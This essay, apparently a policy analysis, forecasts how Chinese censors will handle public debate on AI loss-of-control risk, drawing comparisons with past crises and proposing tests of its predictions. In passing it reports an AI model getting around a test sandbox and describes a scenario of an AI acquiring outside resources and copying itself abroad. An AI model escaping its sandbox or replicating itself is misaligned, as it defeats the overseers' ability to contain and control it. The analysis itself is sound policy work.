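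### Where censors will probably stop people

Chinese writers can attack foreign laboratories almost without limit, and state media have led the way. After Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development in September 2026, *China Daily* described their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the three companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, in a passage quoted by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. A Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering" the same day. Sarah Sun, who founded a Chinese open community for AI safety in Shanghai, made a milder complaint. Amodei had also asked democracies to stop selling advanced chips to China, and Sun said such remarks made the warnings look like a pretext for containment, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

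People can also criticise Chinese companies, at least in general and technical terms. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing and Singapore, found that five of China's ten leading AI companies published safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to United Daily News. Thorbecke reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". Proposals for better testing, monitoring or shutdown procedures carry even less risk, because Xi has asked for them. A journalist who accused a named company of hiding a failure would take more risk, because the company could complain of "malicious hyping".

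The earlier cases give no reason to expect the Party to tolerate discussion of its own use of AI. The government uses AI for censorship and surveillance, which a critic could reasonably call a loss of human control too, for the people subjected to it. But nobody could discuss censorship's role in the spread of SARS, or the Propaganda Department's role in the silence about melamine. The essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September also suggests that this subject will stay closed. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he did not mention human extinction. His main fear was that people would use deepfakes and influence operations to undermine social stability. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026), which introduces a French translation of the essay, likewise concludes that the Party worries most about its hold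 on the political process.

Central leaders will stay beyond criticism, as they did in every earlier case, but it is less clear how much criticism of AI policy will count as criticism of them. Criticising zero-Covid became risky once Xi had tied his authority to it. He has promoted AI for years but has so far asked for both speed and safety, which leaves room to argue about the balance. If he claimed personal credit for winning a race with the United States, calls to slow down could suddenly be treated as attacks on him.

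Organised campaigns will probably draw the heaviest punishments. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government for rules to slow development, according to a New York Times article that Cowhig excerpts. A similar Chinese letter would identify hundreds of people with a shared demand and the means to contact one another. It could alarm the police even without a protest. In an earlier case, they treated a restaurant outing by the parents of sick children as part of a crime. A single professor who asked for the same rules in a lecture would be much safer.

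A serious AI accident inside China would restrict discussion fastest. As in the Sanlu and Changsheng scandals, the authorities would probably tell the media within days to use only official copy, before independent reporters had established much. The government would then name a company, punish its managers and perhaps some local regulators, and announce new rules. National success would give the company limited protection. Sanlu's official standing helped keep it out of the newspapers but did not protect its chairwoman once the story was out.

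Foreign governments might learn of the accident before the Chinese public did. Thorbecke describes the new channel for reporting AI incidents that followed the Trump-Xi summit but doubts it will work well, because Beijing declined an American call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair. If it does work, the result could resemble January 2020, when China was notifying the United States about the virus while its own news sites were under orders to keep to official material.

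### How AI differs from smog, milk and disease

Nobody in China has yet been injured by an AI that escaped control. This lengthens the window for open debate, because there are no victims' parents holding meetings, no compensation to demand and no official who ignored a warning. But it also makes the topic easier to neglect. Families kept asking about food safety because they had to buy food, and newspapers had to cover smog because readers could see it. Interest in loss of control depends much more on what officials, companies and foreign media say about it.

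The authorities can also shorten the AI discussion more easily because there is no public number for AI risk. People would quickly notice if PM2.5 readings stopped, but not if a company that had never published its safety evaluations still published none. Concordia's count is about the closest thing to a public reading, but it measures disclosure rather than the level of danger.

Foreign testers could do part of what the US embassy's air monitor did. Chinese companies increasingly release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine, so laboratories abroad can test them without permission from Beijing. Foreign testers have reported that Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Such findings are occasional and technical, though, and Beijing residents cannot check them for themselves as they could with smog. The Chinese government could also cut off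 access to the models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release, even though Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in July. Rebecca Arcesati, in the same collection, mentions reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models.

Experts lead the AI debate, and for now that helps it last longer. Scientists such as Zeng Yi rarely accuse Chinese institutions of wrongdoing, and officials need their help to draft standards. But a small group is easy to silence. In 2020 the government ended open Chinese research into the origin of Covid-19 with just a rule on the approval of research papers and a few notices to universities. It could end open research on AI accidents the same way, and most of the public might never hear of the rule.

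Rivalry with the United States keeps the debate open longer in two ways. It gives the leadership a diplomatic reason to keep talking about loss of control, because China wants a large role in global AI governance and cannot play it without addressing a danger that worries other governments. It also gives state media a steady supply of American accidents to report.

Rivalry with the United States shortens the debate about slowing down AI. *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Chinese analysts expect American politicians who slow their own laboratories to take matching measures against China, probably through chips, so that nobody can accuse them of handing Beijing a victory. Chinese officials say in public that the country doesn't need American chips, but the analysts admit in private that its AI companies would suffer badly without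 them. A Chinese scholar who recommends a slower pace is therefore recommending something that Washington may be about to impose. In the debate over GM food, the rivalry helped the critics, who could present themselves as defending China against American companies.

On balance, these differences suggest that public debate about AI will stay open longer than it did in any of the emergencies, but on a narrower range of topics. The argument over whether Chinese companies should slow down is the part most likely to close first.

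### What five cases can prove

Central leaders stayed beyond criticism in the debates over SARS, melamine, smog, vaccines and Covid-19. Five out of five sounds like a rule. Let *p* be the true share of leadership-opened debates in which this boundary appears. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding it in all five is *p*⁵. The exact 95 percent interval, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval, takes as its lower limit the value of *p* at which such a result would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

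*p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

The upper limit is 1. The boundary appeared in all five cases, but it could still appear in only about half of all such debates. To raise the lower limit to 90 percent, a researcher would need to find the boundary in 36 cases out of 36.

The window for debate is known to have closed in five of the six cases, all but GM food, which gives an interval of 36 to 99.6 percent for the rate of closing. The length of a window is even harder to predict. The longest closed window lasted roughly 500 times as long as the shortest, so the average of the five would be almost no help in predicting the length of a sixth.

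The cases are also not independent, because the same Party handled all of them and officials learned from one to the next. After 2014, officials also had the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If the five cases count as only three independent ones, the lower limit drops from 48 percent to 29 percent.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, and no formula can correct it. SARS, *Under the Dome* and Li Wenliang are famous abroad partly because of censorship. Suppose the leadership had opened 20 debates since 2003, and censors had harshly restricted five and left 15 alone. Those 15 would have produced no leaked orders, no prisoners and few foreign articles, so a writer who knew only the famous cases would find harsh restriction in five out of five. The true rate would be 25 percent, well below the lower limit just calculated.

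A better sample would select debates that leaders opened, regardless of how they ended. The themes of Politburo study sessions could supply one, since Xinhua announces them and a researcher could follow each for five years. Nobody appears to have done this. Until somebody does, the predictions rest less on counting cases than on the few documents that record the authorities' reasons, such as the judgment against Zhao Lianhai and the CAC files from Hangzhou. These documents show that the motives existed, but not how often officials act on them.

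### Rival forecasts

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an opinion essay headlined "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." This summary of its argument comes from a hostile reply in Global Times, so it may leave out the essay's better points. American researchers fear losing control of AI, but many hesitate to slow down because China would overtake them. The essay argued that they should be patient because China will also panic and clamp down on its own companies.

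Global Times called this fiction. It said that China plans its AI policy, combining promotion with safety measures, and that panic "is simply not how China's governance works". It also predicted that the more unsettled the American debate becomes, the more firmly China will press ahead with its own chips and AI.

Global Times is right that no panic was visible in November 2026. But the claim that Chinese governance does not work by sudden reversals is hard to reconcile with December 2022, when the government dropped zero-Covid within weeks of defending it, or with its reversal on SARS in April 2003. In both cases the leadership held its position until it could no longer hide the damage, then changed course very quickly. If a Chinese AI caused a disaster, a sudden clampdown on the industry would fit that pattern. Without a disaster, rules are more likely to tighten year by year, as they did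 for smog.

A third forecast is that the leadership will never be much frightened, because it trusts its power to switch things off. The New York Times reported this view on 27 September, and other outlets have summarised the article. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) gives the reasoning that because the state kept control of the internet, it can keep control of AI. The Azerbaijani news site Minval says the response to an escaped agent would be to cut the internet, black out the area and punish whoever let it escape. Afra Wang, a technology writer, asked how anyone could persuade the Party to fear something inside a computer when it can turn off a city's electricity. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports a similar mood, with people treating loss of control as a purely American problem.

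The argument works for a model running in one Chinese data centre, but it works badly for the scenario in the CAC's own framework, where an AI obtains outside resources and copies itself, perhaps onto computers abroad. Zero-Covid also casts doubt on the argument, because few governments have ever had so much physical control over a population, and the virus still spread faster than the government could contain it. Some officials evidently see the problem, since they are drafting rules about agents that leave their sandboxes.

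If the leadership trusts that it can shut AI systems down, however, it has little need for public alarm. In 2003 and 2020 it wanted people to accept quarantine, and in 2013 it wanted help against local polluters. An AI policy that relies on company filings and state inspectors requires nothing from the public, so the discussion would remain legal and fairly quiet.

How leaders interpret the first accident will matter too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every incident into a story about general AI, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without assuming that conclusion. They might therefore treat an escaped agent as a cybersecurity failure, close the case once they had found someone responsible, and leave Zeng as free to talk about extinction as before. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks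 Chinese companies take general AI more seriously than most people believe, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal. Their engineers may draw more alarming conclusions from an accident than the ministries do, but would have less freedom to publish them.

Scott Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that putting AI into every part of the economy could bring great growth but also accelerate social unrest. In that case, the first organised complaints about AI would probably come from people who had lost work, and censors would treat the complaints as a public order problem. An essay about superintelligence might easily survive such a crackdown unless laid-off workers began to quote it.

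### Tests to watch for

These predictions are worth little unless something could show them to be wrong. The table gives a date or a deadline for each test.

| Test | When to look | Result that fits the predictions | Result that counts against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual session of the legislature | March 2027 | Alarming articles on AI become rarer for two weeks, then return | No change during the session, or no return by May |
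| Party congress | Summer 2027 to early 2028 | Coverage narrows beforehand; official texts still mention loss of control afterwards | Open argument over the pace of AI runs through the congress, or the phrase *shikong* vanishes from official texts on AI |
| First serious AI accident in China | Three days, one month and one year after the first report | Media use only official copy within days; the topic is open a year later | Chinese reporters investigate a central regulator for more than a month |
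| Removal of a popular Chinese work on AI risk | 7 and 30 days after any work passes 10 million views, until the end of 2028 | Works about American companies stay; works that blame Chinese ministries or ask viewers to act disappear | A work blaming a ministry is still online after 30 days, or censors remove neutral explanations |
| A prosecution over AI risk | Until the end of 2028 | The defendant organised others or revealed an accident | The defendant only discussed extinction in general terms |

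The first two events in the table have fairly predictable dates, because the legislature normally meets in March and the Party congress meets every five years, most recently in October 2022. Propaganda officials suppressed bad news before the legislature met in 2003 and before the Olympics in 2008, so some narrowing of the debate in the summer of 2027 would be routine and would not show that attitudes to AI had changed. The debate in the months after the congress will be a better guide to those attitudes.

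The accident test works only if someone learns of the accident. Thorbecke thinks troubling behaviour by a Chinese system is only a matter of time, because nearly 1,000 large language models compete in China and companies are investing heavily in agents. But the government may manage to keep a small incident secret. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that an authoritarian government's bungling made the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster worse. If foreign testers or customers report a failure first, it would be useful to measure how long Chinese media take to mention it.

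If someone in the AI debate is prosecuted, the charge may not mention AI, so the case would need careful interpretation. Courts convicted Ren Zhiqiang and the managers of *Southern Metropolis Daily* of corruption, and Jiang Yanyong's detention in 2004 had more to do with 1989 than with SARS. An AI researcher imprisoned for bribery or leaking secrets might also be guilty of it. The dates of the person's last public statements and any evidence the court lists will usually be more informative than the name of the offence.
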